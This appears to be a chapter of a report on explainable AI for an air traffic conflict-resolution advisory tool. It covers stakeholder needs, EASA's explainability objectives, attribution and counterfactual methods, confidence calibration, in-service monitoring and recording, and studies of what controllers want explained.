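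Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) directly compared developers and end users in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*. They followed the design of a warning system in a Zurich intensive care unit for about a year. The system predicts whether a patient who has had a certain kind of brain haemorrhage will lose blood supply to part of the brain within 48 hours. The researchers surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, ran a focus group and held 11 interviews.

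The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so they displayed how much each input contributed to the risk score. But clinicians wanted to know whether the score made sense for their patient. One doctor said, "I am not a mathematician," and asked instead what the team had done on the day the risk rose and whether a particular drug would lower it.

Developers and clinicians also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Developers relied on the data, while clinicians gave more weight to examining the patient, for example to see whether an arm still moved. Developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, but clinicians trusted it when it agreed with established medical knowledge. One doctor saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the score, knew of no such relationship, and wondered whether it was a random correlation. The suspicion was fair because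 the developers had trained the model on 143 patients with 60 candidate factors.

The study is good evidence about the clinicians but much weaker evidence about developers in general, because only four of its 112 participants were developers, and all four worked on the same system.

Its findings also show a risk in simply giving end users what they ask for. If clinicians trust only results that match what they already believe, they are least likely to trust the system when it provides new information. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose alerts had to be held back until symptoms appeared, because clinicians did not trust earlier alerts. The equivalent in air traffic control would be a tool that controllers trust only about conflicts they have already seen.

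*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, found that clinicians considered explanations particularly important when the AI's result differed from their own judgement. Not everyone thought explanations were essential, and some clinicians pointed out that nobody questions clinicians' reasoning either: "We work in a complete black box".

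Many of a controller's what-if questions are easier to answer than the doctor's question about the drug. The Zurich model learned correlations, so entering a different value might lower the score without lowering the patient's actual risk. But if a controller asks what would happen if B turned 5 degrees left, software can calculate the closest distance (5.4 miles) from geometry, without using the network. Software could therefore answer many "why not?" questions reliably, though its answers would explain only the traffic and not the network.

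Other research suggests that domain experts use explanations differently from other end users. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), experts used explanations to check the AI against their own knowledge, whereas non-specialists treated them as a source of knowledge, though mostly an insufficient one. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people explanations of how a neural network had classified handwritten digits. Participants' response times and judgements of whether a classification was correct differed markedly between familiar numerals and those of Kannada, an Indian script. Volunteers without air traffic training are therefore poor substitutes for controllers in tests of explanations.

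### People who fit neither group

A controller is an end user but also a domain expert, so they can often check an advisory without help from the tool. Several other people in and around the control centre are harder to classify.

A supervisor may never act on a single advisory but has to decide whether the sector should keep using the tool, and so needs information about a whole shift's advisories. An instructor needs to know in what kinds of traffic the tool tends to go wrong, described so that a trainee will recognise them. A maintenance engineer has technical training, though not necessarily in AI, and mainly needs to find out whether a fault is in the radar feed, the network connection or the tool itself.

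The authority's certifiers need development explainability, and they also need to see the controller's explanation to judge whether it is adequate. Investigators need both kinds too. After a loss of separation between A and B, they would have to establish what the tool calculated and what the controller could see on the screen at that moment. EASA groups investigators with developers, which covers only what the tool calculated. The pilot of B has to fly the turn without ever seeing the tool.

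It seems better to start from the decision each person faces, because two people with the same job title may face different decisions, and one person may face several. For example, a controller who also trains others needs an instructor's explanation on some days. More categories don't necessarily help. One scheme cited in the study of dairy farmers has four groups (developers, theorists, ethicists and users), but it would still put the controller, the supervisor and the instructor together as users.

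The list will vary from one control centre to another. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* that developers often struggle to identify their users because they hope one system will suit a broad range of people. They add that development usually happens entirely away from the users.

A team can fill in the list by asking stakeholders what they want explained. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends consulting representative samples of all stakeholders, and describes an earlier study that gave 16 stakeholders scenarios from the nuclear industry and asked what they would want to know. A team could do the same with A and B, and let people ask their own questions before showing them a menu like the one in the drone study.

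The table below is a starting point for such interviews, and its questions are guesses for the interviewees to correct. According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), an explainability requirement must state who needs the explanation and in what context, as well as its form, its level of detail and the criteria for checking it. The table covers only the first two, so it is not yet a set of requirements.

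| Person | Decision they face | Question they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Executive controller | Whether to accept, change or reject the turn, within minutes | Why not turn B 5 degrees left, behind A? |
| Planner | Whether to telephone the next sector | Will B be back on its track before the boundary? |
| Pilot of B | Whether the aircraft can comply | How long will this heading last, and what is it for? |
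| Supervisor | Whether the sector should go on using the tool today | Have its turns been unusually large on this shift, and is anything wrong with its data? |
| Instructor | What to teach controllers about the tool's weaknesses | In what kinds of traffic does it propose poor turns or miss conflicts? |
| Maintenance engineer | Whether to repair a data feed or take the tool out of service | Did the tool receive the correct positions, speeds and wind for A and B? |
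| Developer | Whether to change the model or its training data | Which inputs led to a 25-degree turn, and does the same thing happen in similar cases? |
| Certifier | Whether to approve the tool, and with what limits | What evidence is there that its turns keep aircraft 5 miles apart throughout the operational design domain? |
| Investigator | What caused a loss of separation, and what to recommend | What did the tool calculate, what did the screen show, and when? |

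## Specify what developers, authorities and investigators need

Developers, certifiers, investigators and maintenance engineers can study aircraft B's turn without a pilot waiting for an answer. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper, Issue 02) contains nine objectives for them. EXP-01 to EXP-03 cover who needs an explanation, what for, and by what method. EXP-04 to EXP-08 cover confidence and monitoring, and EXP-09 covers recorded data. The objectives are a good outline for a specification, but the applicant has to supply nearly all the thresholds.

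Issue 02's numbering is the safest to use for now because EASA is basing its rules on that issue. A team should keep a table matching each objective to the corresponding text in the drafts of Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07, and update it when EASA publishes the final versions. EXP-03 is probably the most likely to change, because the methods it names suit networks that process images, and the draft of Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

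### Needs that somebody can check

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Expertise includes the applicant's assumptions about their training, which are easy to leave out. An accident investigator may have spent years reading radar recordings but never seen an attribution chart, in which case a file full of these charts would be of little use. Mehmeti and colleagues treat explanation for governance and maintenance as a separate type, which is a good reason to add the service provider's safety manager to the list.

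Under EXP-02, the applicant states what developers, authorities and investigators each need. EASA expects these statements to serve at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, detection of any bias that remains after training, and absence of unintended behaviour.

The input-output link matters because engineers cannot trace a network's output back to a written requirement, as they can with conventional software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes this to the training process and the weights, which no requirement specifies. It quotes Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues' *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A trained network still normally gives the same output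 for the same input, so "statistical" doesn't mean that it behaves at random.

Residual bias is easier to look for. Suppose developers trained the tool on a sector with a military area to the west, where nearly all the recorded turns went right. The tool may remain biased toward right turns in sectors where nothing prevents a left turn. An engineer can test for this by mirroring the traffic. With no wind and no other constraints, swapping left and right in the input should reverse the direction of the turn.

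Absence of unintended behaviour is the hardest of these goals because it is a claim about every situation the tool could meet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can establish it across a large input space. An alternative is formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a property holds for all inputs in a given range. The program Reluplex proved ten such properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For the advisory tool, a comparable property might be that it proposes nothing when the only two aircraft in the sector will pass more than 20 miles apart. But a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified, and explanations of odd outputs are one way to identify which properties to specify.

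The needs in the table below are specific enough to fail. The thresholds are placeholders.

| Person | What they must be able to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name the aircraft whose removal from the input changes a proposed turn by more than 5 degrees | A developer who did not train the model does this for 20 recorded advisories in a day |
| Certifier | Find the number of test cases, the error rate and the known failures for any part of the operational design domain | The certifier picks ten parts and finds the evidence without help |
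| Maintenance engineer | Tell a faulty data feed from a fault in the tool | The engineer locates faults that a colleague has planted in each |
| Investigator | Reconstruct what the tool received, calculated and displayed, and what the controller did | A rerun of the recorded inputs gives the recorded turn |

The certifier's row should cover access to the evidence as well as its content. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities settle early which evidence they can review directly and which may need independent assessment. If nobody at the authority can read the developer's analysis, the specification should name who will read it instead.

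EASA treats learning assurance, its programme of checks on data, training and testing, as a prerequisite for explainability because it considers explaining a model impractical without confidence in the model's performance. But it also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance. In practice, developers will work on both at the same time, because explanations help engineers most while the model is still making errors.

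### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses methods that explain the whole model, single outputs, or both. EASA's examples for whole models include "maximally activating inputs", the inputs that most strongly activate some part of a network. EASA took the examples from work on image recognition and calls them illustrative, but some also apply to air traffic control. An engineer could search for the traffic situations in which the advisory tool proposes its largest turns, then ask a controller whether those turns make sense.

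Shapley-value attribution, often computed with software called SHAP, is a widely used technique for explaining single outputs. It is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a model predicts how late a flight will take off, using the weather and the length of the runway queue. With neither input, it predicts a baseline of 5 minutes. It predicts 9 minutes with the weather alone and 11 with the queue alone. With both, it predicts 19 minutes, which is 14 above the baseline, and the engineer wants to know how much each input contributed to the increase.

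Each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Adding weather first raises the prediction from 5 to 9 minutes, a contribution of 4. Adding it after the queue raises the prediction from 11 to 19 minutes, a contribution of 8. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so the value for weather is (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 minutes. The queue contributes 6 minutes if added first and 10 if added second, so its value is 8 minutes. The two values add up to the full 14-minute increase.

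For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. If there are two inputs in total, this fraction is always one half.

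Software can draw the result as a chart that starts at the baseline and moves up or down by each input's share. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) shows one for an applicant whom a model judged ineligible for credit. The chart starts at 0.7, the average score for "good credit", and the applicant's details lower the score to 0.32.

An engineer can use these shares to check whether a prediction depends on sensible factors. If the aircraft's registration accounted for 5 of the 14 minutes, something would be wrong with the model or its training data. Averages over thousands of flights can reveal bias. If one airline's name adds 3 minutes regardless of the weather and the queue, the airline may really be slow, or the data may come mostly from its worst season. The engineer can also compare the averages before and after retraining to see whether a correction worked.

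Among other things, though, the shares hide the interaction between weather and the queue. Weather alone adds 4 minutes and the queue alone adds 6. The other 4 minutes arise only when the two occur together, and the method splits them equally. If a manager reads "queue: 8 minutes" and clears the queue, the prediction falls from 19 minutes to 9, a drop of 10 minutes rather than 8.

The shares also depend on the baseline. A model normally needs all its inputs, so the software fills in the missing ones, typically with values from a sample of past flights. If the engineer took the sample from days with the same bad weather, the baseline would be 9 minutes. The software would then attribute 10 minutes to the queue and none to the weather, for the same flight and model. A specification should therefore fix this sample, and the chart should name it.

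The shares also do not describe causes in the world. If the storm created the queue, most of the delay is due to the weather, even if the chart shows otherwise. And if the flight actually leaves 40 minutes late because a pilot is missing, the shares will still add up to the model's prediction, which was wrong.

Real models have more inputs, so exact calculation takes a lot of computation. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) applied SHAP to a model with 29 inputs that classifies how closely flights keep to a continuous descent. Those inputs form about 537 million possible sets, so software has to use shortcuts or samples. The paper also notes that Shapley values do not show the conditions under which a prediction would change, so it builds a set of if-then rules from the three most influential inputs. Engineers and controllers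 can discuss such rules more easily, but the rules form a second model, and a developer who relies on them needs to know how often its predictions differ from those of the first.

### Surrogates, saliency maps and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple formula that approximates a complicated model around one case. LIME is a well-known way to produce one. To explain B's turn, an engineer would generate several hundred variations on the recorded traffic, run the tool on each, and fit a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula might give a turn of 25 degrees, minus 3 degrees for every extra mile between B and the crossing point.

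This formula would be easy to read and check, but it would become inaccurate with fairly small changes in the traffic. If B were 3.1 miles further back, the two aircraft would pass 5 miles apart without a turn, but the formula would still give a turn of about 16 degrees. A surrogate is least reliable near such a threshold, and those are the cases an engineer most wants to understand. The formula also depends on how widely the engineer varies the traffic, so the report on a case should include that range and a measure of how well the formula fits.

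The word "surrogate" can be ambiguous in a specification. EASA uses "surrogate model" for a learned model that replaces a slower physical calculation, while in LIME the surrogate is a model that approximates the learned model being explained.

Saliency maps, like the bar chart that Mehmeti and colleagues drew for their routing program, show how sharply an output changes when each input changes slightly. The software works backwards through the network from the output to calculate the slope for each input. This is much faster than trying combinations of inputs, but the slopes are in different units. Suppose the score for B's turn changes by 0.4 for each mile of B's position and by 0.1 for each degree of its heading. Position looks four times as important, but if the data are typically off by a quarter of a mile in position and 5 degrees in heading, the position error changes the score by only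 0.1 and the heading error by 0.5.

A related technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a prediction back through the network's layers, dividing it up at each one. Theis and colleagues report that it can show when a network made a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. They say it applies to any type of model, but it needs access to the network's layers, so an authority could not use it on a tool whose manufacturer supplies only inputs and outputs.

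Some networks also calculate attention scores, which weight one part of the input against another. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) used them to show which aircraft most influenced the others in a model of traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea. For conflict resolution, ranking aircraft may be more useful than ranking inputs such as position, speed and level, which mean little separately. An engineer will usually want to know which other aircraft the tool took into account.

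A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the output to change. The engineer gradually moves B back along its track until the tool stops proposing a turn. Geometry shows that B no longer needs one when it is 47.1 miles from the crossing. If the tool keeps proposing turns until B is 50 miles away, it is turning aircraft that would have passed 7.1 miles apart, and the engineer can ask whether anyone intended that margin. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to an ordinary engineering test, because it produces a number that can be compared with a requirement. It needs limits on which inputs may change and by how much, or the software may give an unrealistic answer, such as that the conflict would disappear if B flew at 900 knots.

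### Whether the methods help to find faults

The case for using these methods in certification rests more on argument than on trials. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares them to inspecting a structure. Historical tests show how well a model performed, while attribution can reveal whether it relies on physically meaningful inputs or on accidental correlations. But a large attribution value is often harder to interpret than a crack in a wing, as with the no-fly zone that never moved during the routing program's training.

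The developers surveyed in *Explainability for Embedding AI* were lukewarm about attribution methods for finding faults, but the study collected opinions rather than counting the faults people found. Developers may undervalue a method that helps them or like one that misleads them.

A company could test at modest cost whether the charts help engineers find faults in its own tool. It could prepare several versions with planted faults, such as one that reads the wind from the wrong direction and one that ignores aircraft in the descent. All the engineers would get the logs and test results, and half would also get the charts. The company would then compare how many faults each group found, how long they took, and how often they blamed a part that was working. Some versions should have no fault, to check whether the charts lead engineers to report problems that don't exist.

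Controllers should take part in the search. In the study by Procter and colleagues, controllers who watched Hawk noticed, just from the traffic, that an aircraft had stayed on a vector for too long. An engineer with an attribution chart would have had no particular reason to examine that case.

Whatever method finds a fault, the repair can spoil the evidence. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation on the test data needs careful control, or it will invalidate the guarantees about how the model performs on new data. If an engineer studies explanations of failures in the test set and retrains the model to remove them, those cases no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar traffic. The specification should set aside one collection of cases for diagnosis and another for the final test. (There is also the question of whether an explanation describes what the model really did, which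 needs tests of its own.)

### Confidence and the limits of the design

Under EXP-04, the applicant designs the system so that it can indicate a level of confidence in its output. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 90% turn out right about 90% of the time. (Issue 02 defines a calibrated model as one that produces "calibrated probabilities", which is not much help.)

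To check calibration, an engineer groups past outputs by their stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. If the tool marked 200 turns as 90% certain to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, about 180 should have done so. If only 160 did, the tool is overconfident. The engineer can then apply a correction that turns 90% into 80%, and test it on new cases. Much of the counting has to happen in a simulator, because controllers will change or reject some of the turns, and nobody can observe how those would have ended.

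The applicant also has to define what the percentage refers to. A turn isn't true or false the way a prediction is, so "90% confident" could mean a 90% chance that the turn keeps the aircraft apart or that it is the best turn available. The scores inside a network like the routing program's estimate future points in the training game and need not behave like probabilities, so they don't define the percentage.

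A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. If 2% of the aircraft pairs in a sector come into conflict, a tool that gives every pair a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which pairs are more likely to conflict. High confidence also takes many cases to verify. An engineer needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence.

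The next objectives require the system to monitor itself in service. Under EXP-05, it checks that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A range check might accept only speeds between 250 and 520 knots. A distribution check looks for unusual combinations of values. A speed of 480 knots and a level of 5,000 feet are each normal, but an airliner doing 480 knots at 5,000 feet probably never appeared in the training data. Cima and colleagues call matching the inputs to the expected distribution a prerequisite for any guarantee about new data.

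Under EXP-06, the system checks that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits. This is harder because the right answer isn't known yet. For a proposed turn, a separate program can use geometry to calculate the closest distance between the aircraft and flag anything under 5 miles. For a predicted delay, the check has to wait until the aircraft takes off. EXP-07 adds a check that confidence has not fallen below a set minimum, and EXP-08 adds the results of all these checks to the recorded data.

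All this assumes that the boundary is in the right place. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this as a key remaining difficulty, because EASA gives little guidance on how to get from assumptions about the whole operation to a design domain for the learned component. EASA also wants evidence that the domain contains no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into many-dimensional boxes ("hypercubes") and check the data and the model's stability in each.

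The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Two aircraft, each with two position coordinates, a level, a speed and a heading, make ten inputs. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 10 billion boxes, and a third aircraft raises the number to a million billion. Many of these boxes are impossible or equivalent. A crossing conflict in the north of a sector has the same geometry as one in the south, so the engineer can merge their boxes. But merging them assumes that the network behaves the same way in both, which also needs testing.

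### What to record, and for whom

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record and retrieve the data people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the end user. Recording starts no later than the system does and continues for as long as it operates. EASA distinguishes three uses for this data.

The organisation that uses the system, here the air traffic service provider, monitors whether people are operating it safely and whether the organisation's precautions work. It might track how often controllers reject suggested turns, and whether they accept any in less time than it takes to read them. The designer continuously assesses whether the system still behaves as expected. EASA gives the example of drift, in which the inputs gradually move away from those the designer assumed. New routes through the sector could cause drift by making crossings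 at 120 degrees common when the training data had few. Official safety investigators use the data with other recordings to reconstruct an accident or serious incident, with the aim of preventing another rather than establishing responsibility.

Both kinds of monitoring need enough data to detect a deviation from expected behaviour, determine its nature, time and severity, and follow trends over longer periods. An investigation needs enough data to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, identify any moment when communication between the system and the user broke down, and find unexpected behaviour relevant to the event. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings, or even images of what the user did at the workstation.

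One system may serve all these uses, and a dedicated recorder outside the AI system is often preferable. A company that builds separate recorders for safety monitoring and for investigations should store the results of the self-checks in both. EXP-08 includes those results in the data for safety monitoring, but EASA's list for investigators doesn't mention them. After a loss of separation, investigators would need to establish early on whether the tool had detected that its inputs were outside the design domain.

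A ground-based tool needs a recorder that keeps its data for long periods without power, and software that converts the data into a readable form, but it doesn't need the crash-resistant memory that EASA expects on board aircraft. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging by AI systems, adds events that may indicate a substantial modification, which for this tool would include every update of the model. It also covers log protection and privacy. The same recording of a controller's voice and screen could serve both an investigator who does not assign blame and an employer who might, so the specification should state who may open which parts of it.

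### A sample record

The record below continues the case of aircraft A and B. It adds a third aircraft, C, which flies 8 miles west of B on a parallel track, at the same speed and level. The example also assumes that the tool treats a conflict as solved once the controller accepts a turn.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 05:58:00 | Recording starts; tool version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the model file | EXP-09 |
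| 10:00:00 | Inputs: A 40 miles west of the crossing point, heading 090; B 44 miles south, heading 360; C 8 miles west of B, heading 360; all at 35,000 feet and 480 knots; no wind, data 4 minutes old | EXP-09 |
| 10:00:00 | Input check: within the operational design domain | EXP-05, EXP-08 |
| 10:00:01 | Output: A and B in conflict, closest distance 2.8 miles at 10:05:15 | EXP-09 |
| 10:00:01 | Output: B to turn right onto heading 025 at once, then 335 to rejoin its track; closest distance 5.7 miles at 10:05:30 | EXP-09 |
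| 10:00:01 | Confidence that A and B stay at least 5 miles apart: 97%; output and confidence checks normal | EXP-04, EXP-06 to EXP-08 |
| 10:00:02 | Screen image: the proposed turn and the predicted distance | EXP-09 |
| 10:00:14 | Controller accepts the turn | EXP-09 |
| 10:00:18 | Voice: controller gives B heading 025; pilot reads it back by 10:00:24 | EXP-09 |
| 10:00:35 | Radar: B begins the turn | EXP-09 |
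| 10:03:15 | Radar: B turns onto heading 335, after the planned time on the first heading | EXP-09 |
| 10:05:29 | Radar: A and B 4.5 miles apart, below the separation minimum | EXP-09 |

An investigator can establish from this that the tool's arithmetic was correct for an immediate turn. B began the turn 35 seconds later, after the usual decision, radio call and readback, so it was still east of its track when A came through the crossing point and continued east. In this simplified geometry, B had to begin the turn within about 22 seconds. Every check was normal because the separate closest-distance calculation also assumed an immediate turn. A record that ended when the controller accepted the advisory would have shown that the advisory was sound and left the loss of separation unexplained.

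Building a realistic delay into both calculations would fix this. Agent Mallard, which simulates slow pilot responses before it accepts a manoeuvre, would probably have rejected this turn.

The record doesn't show why the tool proposed turning B to the right. Avoiding C would be a good reason, since a 5-degree left turn would have brought B to about 4.2 miles from C by the time B passed A. But a controller could give that reason whether or not the tool had used it. To find out whether it did, the investigator can rerun the recorded case with C deleted. If the tool still proposes 25 degrees to the right, C made no difference to the choice, which may instead reflect a preference learned in training.

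The rerun requires the exact version of the model, its settings, and any information the tool had carried over from earlier. EASA's list for investigators does not explicitly include any of these, so the specification should. The investigator should also run the case once with nothing changed. If the tool does not reproduce the recorded turn, either the record is incomplete or the software does not run the same way twice, and no conclusion about C would be reliable until the investigator knows which.

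## Find out what controllers need, and why

An unhelpful explanation uses up part of the five minutes a controller has before aircraft A and B meet, whereas an engineer can look for a better one the next day. Design teams have often written the controller's explanation themselves, built a display around it and only then asked controllers for their opinion. In some experiments of this kind, controllers preferred the display with no explanation. Fennedy and colleagues therefore began by asking whether controllers need explanations at all, and if so, what for.

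### Start with the work

The Singapore-led team interviewed eight licensed controllers from four nations by video call, for 2 to 3.5 hours each. After some questions about AI, the researchers asked how instructors had explained things during the controllers' training. All eight said those explanations had been very important. In the simulator, an instructor may pause the traffic, point at the radar screen and talk. One controller said written instructions would take too long when traffic is changing quickly.

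Three of the eight said that every trainer explains the same situation differently. Some trainers rely on instinct and others on calculation. One controller said that experienced people find it hard to explain from a beginner's point of view, just as they would struggle to explain how to walk. A design team that asks one senior controller to write a model explanation will therefore get one person's style, and the explanation may leave out steps a newcomer needs.

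The researchers then described a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed a vector for one aircraft and a level change for the other. They went through 11 goals that a controller might have at that moment, in a different random order for each person. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether the controller would need an explanation, and what it should contain. Jin (2021) devised the original goals in *EUCA* for non-technical users of AI in general, with test cases such as estimating house prices and predicting diabetes risk.

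Because this method starts with a given tool, it leaves controllers little room to say they need help with something else. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) instead started with controllers' existing work when designing CODA, a prototype assistant that takes over minor support tasks but never separation. They held three workshops with eight controllers who teach at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse and a few students. In the first workshop, participants listed their routine activities and burdens before anyone discussed automation. They then said which tasks should stay with the controller and what they would need to know before handing over a task. The designers later presented mock-ups and changed them in response to controllers' comments. For example, they removed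 a separate column for unassigned tasks after controllers questioned why it was there.

The CODA team also had a sensible rule for feedback from small groups. It gave weight to comments that several people made, but one expert's comment could change the design if it exposed a dangerous ambiguity, such as doubt about who was responsible for a task. For example, if seven controllers are happy with a display but an eighth points out that it could be mistaken for a clearance already issued, the team should act on the eighth controller's comment.

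### What the eight controllers wanted

The table summarises the answers that Fennedy and colleagues collected.

| The controller's situation | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on an action and the reasons for it | 8 of 8 |
| Telling a supervisor why the advisory is the safest option | 7 |
| Working out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Learning from the AI about complex traffic and new solutions | 6 |
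| Checking that the advisory is safe | Strong need |
| Noticing that the AI favours higher aircraft over equally urgent lower ones | Strong need |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | 4 |
| Adjusting the advisory to suit the traffic flow | 4 |
| Considering whether the advisory would disrupt another sector | 4 |
| Doubting the advisory for lack of experience with the system | 1, and 2 more on request |
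| Agreeing with the advisory | 1, on request |

Controllers understandably don't want to read about an advisory they agree with, but their agreement doesn't show that the advisory is right. Suppose the controller and the tool both miss C, the aircraft flying 8 miles west of B. The tool might then suggest the same small left turn for B that the controller had planned, and the controller would see no reason to ask for an explanation. So the display should always mark the aircraft that the tool took into account, which adds almost nothing to read.

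Procter and colleagues tested this kind of marking after discussing it with controllers. For any selected flight, the display highlighted the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what the flight can safely do. The highlighting helped controllers spot a mistake by Hawk, the rule-based agent. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the other was only 12 knots faster. At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles.

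An explanation could help most when a controller disagrees with an advisory, yet only half of the eight controllers wanted one then. One said that after rejecting an advisory they mostly had no use for its reasons. Another said an explanation could completely change their decision. Both attitudes are reasonable, but ignoring the reasons is dangerous if the tool has detected something that makes the controller's own plan unsafe. In that case, the advisory itself should include what the tool detected, so that the controller sees it before deciding.

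Five controllers saw no use for explanations when they already doubted the system. One of them argued that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation too. But another controller wanted explanations in order to become comfortable with the system. EASA treats explanation as only one influence on trust, alongside the system's maturity, its predictability and the user's experience with it. A manufacturer facing doubtful controllers would probably do better to show them how the tool performed on traffic they know.

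The controllers who wanted to know why similar conflicts got different advice suspected they might have missed something. Two controllers said that these explanations, and explanations meant for learning, mattered more after live operations than during them. One of them wanted no creativity in live traffic, because it makes a controller unpredictable to colleagues.

### Why reports came first in one list and last in another

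Fennedy and colleagues also asked the controllers to rank the goals by importance, with ties allowed. Checking safety had a median rank of 1.5, and calibrating trust in a new system had 3.25. Reports came near the bottom at 9.25 and talking to supervisors came last at 9.5, even though these were the two goals for which the most controllers wanted explanations.

The two results do not conflict, because they concern different questions. Controllers ranked reports low because paperwork doesn't affect the quality of live control, and one called it work for managers. But nobody can write a report without reasons, whereas a controller may be able to check safety from a single predicted distance. A team that only counted requests would build a reporting aid first. Starting with the small amount of information that supports the safety check would be wiser, because a mistake there could do far more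 harm.

The wording of the cards probably also inflated the demand for explanations. On the card about reports, the controller had to document an action "and its rationale", and on the card about supervisors, they had to "explain why it is the safest option". Anyone who accepted those premises needed an explanation. A more neutral card would read, "You have to file a report after this shift", and let the controller decide whether to mention the AI's reasons.

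Controllers wanted, among other things, help writing reports. Two insisted that the report should give their own point of view, and two noted that AI could word it to protect them. If the same software produces both a protective account and the record of how the tool reached its advice, an investigator may have trouble telling them apart. A specification should treat drafting help as a separate function and prevent it from altering the tool's logged reasons.

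The ranking itself is weak evidence of the controllers' priorities. Fennedy and colleagues used a Friedman test, which averages the ranks for each goal and measures how far the averages lie from the middle rank, here 6. The result, χ²(10) = 16.05, p = .098, does not meet the usual 5% threshold. If all eight controllers had ranked the goals at random, differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Dividing 16.05 by 80 (eight controllers times ten, one less than the number of goals) gives a Kendall's W of about 0.2, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. A test with eight people can easily miss a real difference, so controllers may still consider some goals more important than others, but the order is too uncertain to use as a list of priorities.

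The counts are uncertain too. The researchers recruited the eight controllers online, so they were not a random sample. Even for a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from 63% to 100% of all controllers for eight out of eight, and from 35% to 97% for six out of eight. Only three of the eight controllers had a rating for area control, the en-route work in which A and B would meet. The others worked in approach control, near airports, and two of them also worked in the tower.

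The controllers were also judging an imaginary system, without live traffic, after a long conversation about how much explanations had helped them in training. That may have encouraged them to ask for more explanation, although most still declined it when they agreed with the advice.

Eight controllers can reveal needs that a design team had not thought of, in words that other controllers will recognise. They can also disprove the assumption that every advisory needs an explanation. They cannot show how common each need is, or whether meeting it leads to better decisions. A team building the tool for A and B could show the same cards, with the wording corrected, to controllers from the sectors where the tool will be used, and use recorded conflicts instead of an imagined one.

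### How controllers learn what a tool is good for

Interviews tend to miss what people do without thinking about it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) therefore watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. The tools included conventional conflict warnings, so the study shows how trust in existing software develops. Trust in a learned system may develop differently.

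Controllers relied on tools they knew to be imperfect. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so the skill was in weeding them out. Another put a tool's success rate at 90% and watched the remaining cases more carefully, having "been caught out here before". Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours", meaning that a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others and keeps adjusting the boundaries with experience.

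Much of this knowledge passes between colleagues. Controllers in Britain work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and members of a watch share tips about their tools. Different watches use the same equipment in slightly different ways, so anyone gathering requirements should talk to more than one watch. Otherwise they may mistake one watch's habit for a general need.

The ethnography adds that controllers have to learn over weeks what kinds of traffic a tool tends to handle badly, a need the 11 cards address only indirectly. An explanation of a single turn helps if it shows enough of the circumstances for controllers to see a pattern. For example, if the tool repeatedly treats slow catch-ups as threats, a display of the relevant aircraft will let controllers notice.

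Retraining the model can make what controllers have learned about the tool wrong. If they have learned to ignore its warnings about slow catch-ups, they may keep ignoring those warnings after an update makes them accurate. Before each update, the developer should run recorded traffic through the old and new versions and tell controllers where the advice differs. The description should use terms such as "fewer warnings when one aircraft follows another", because a list of changes to the network would not help controllers.

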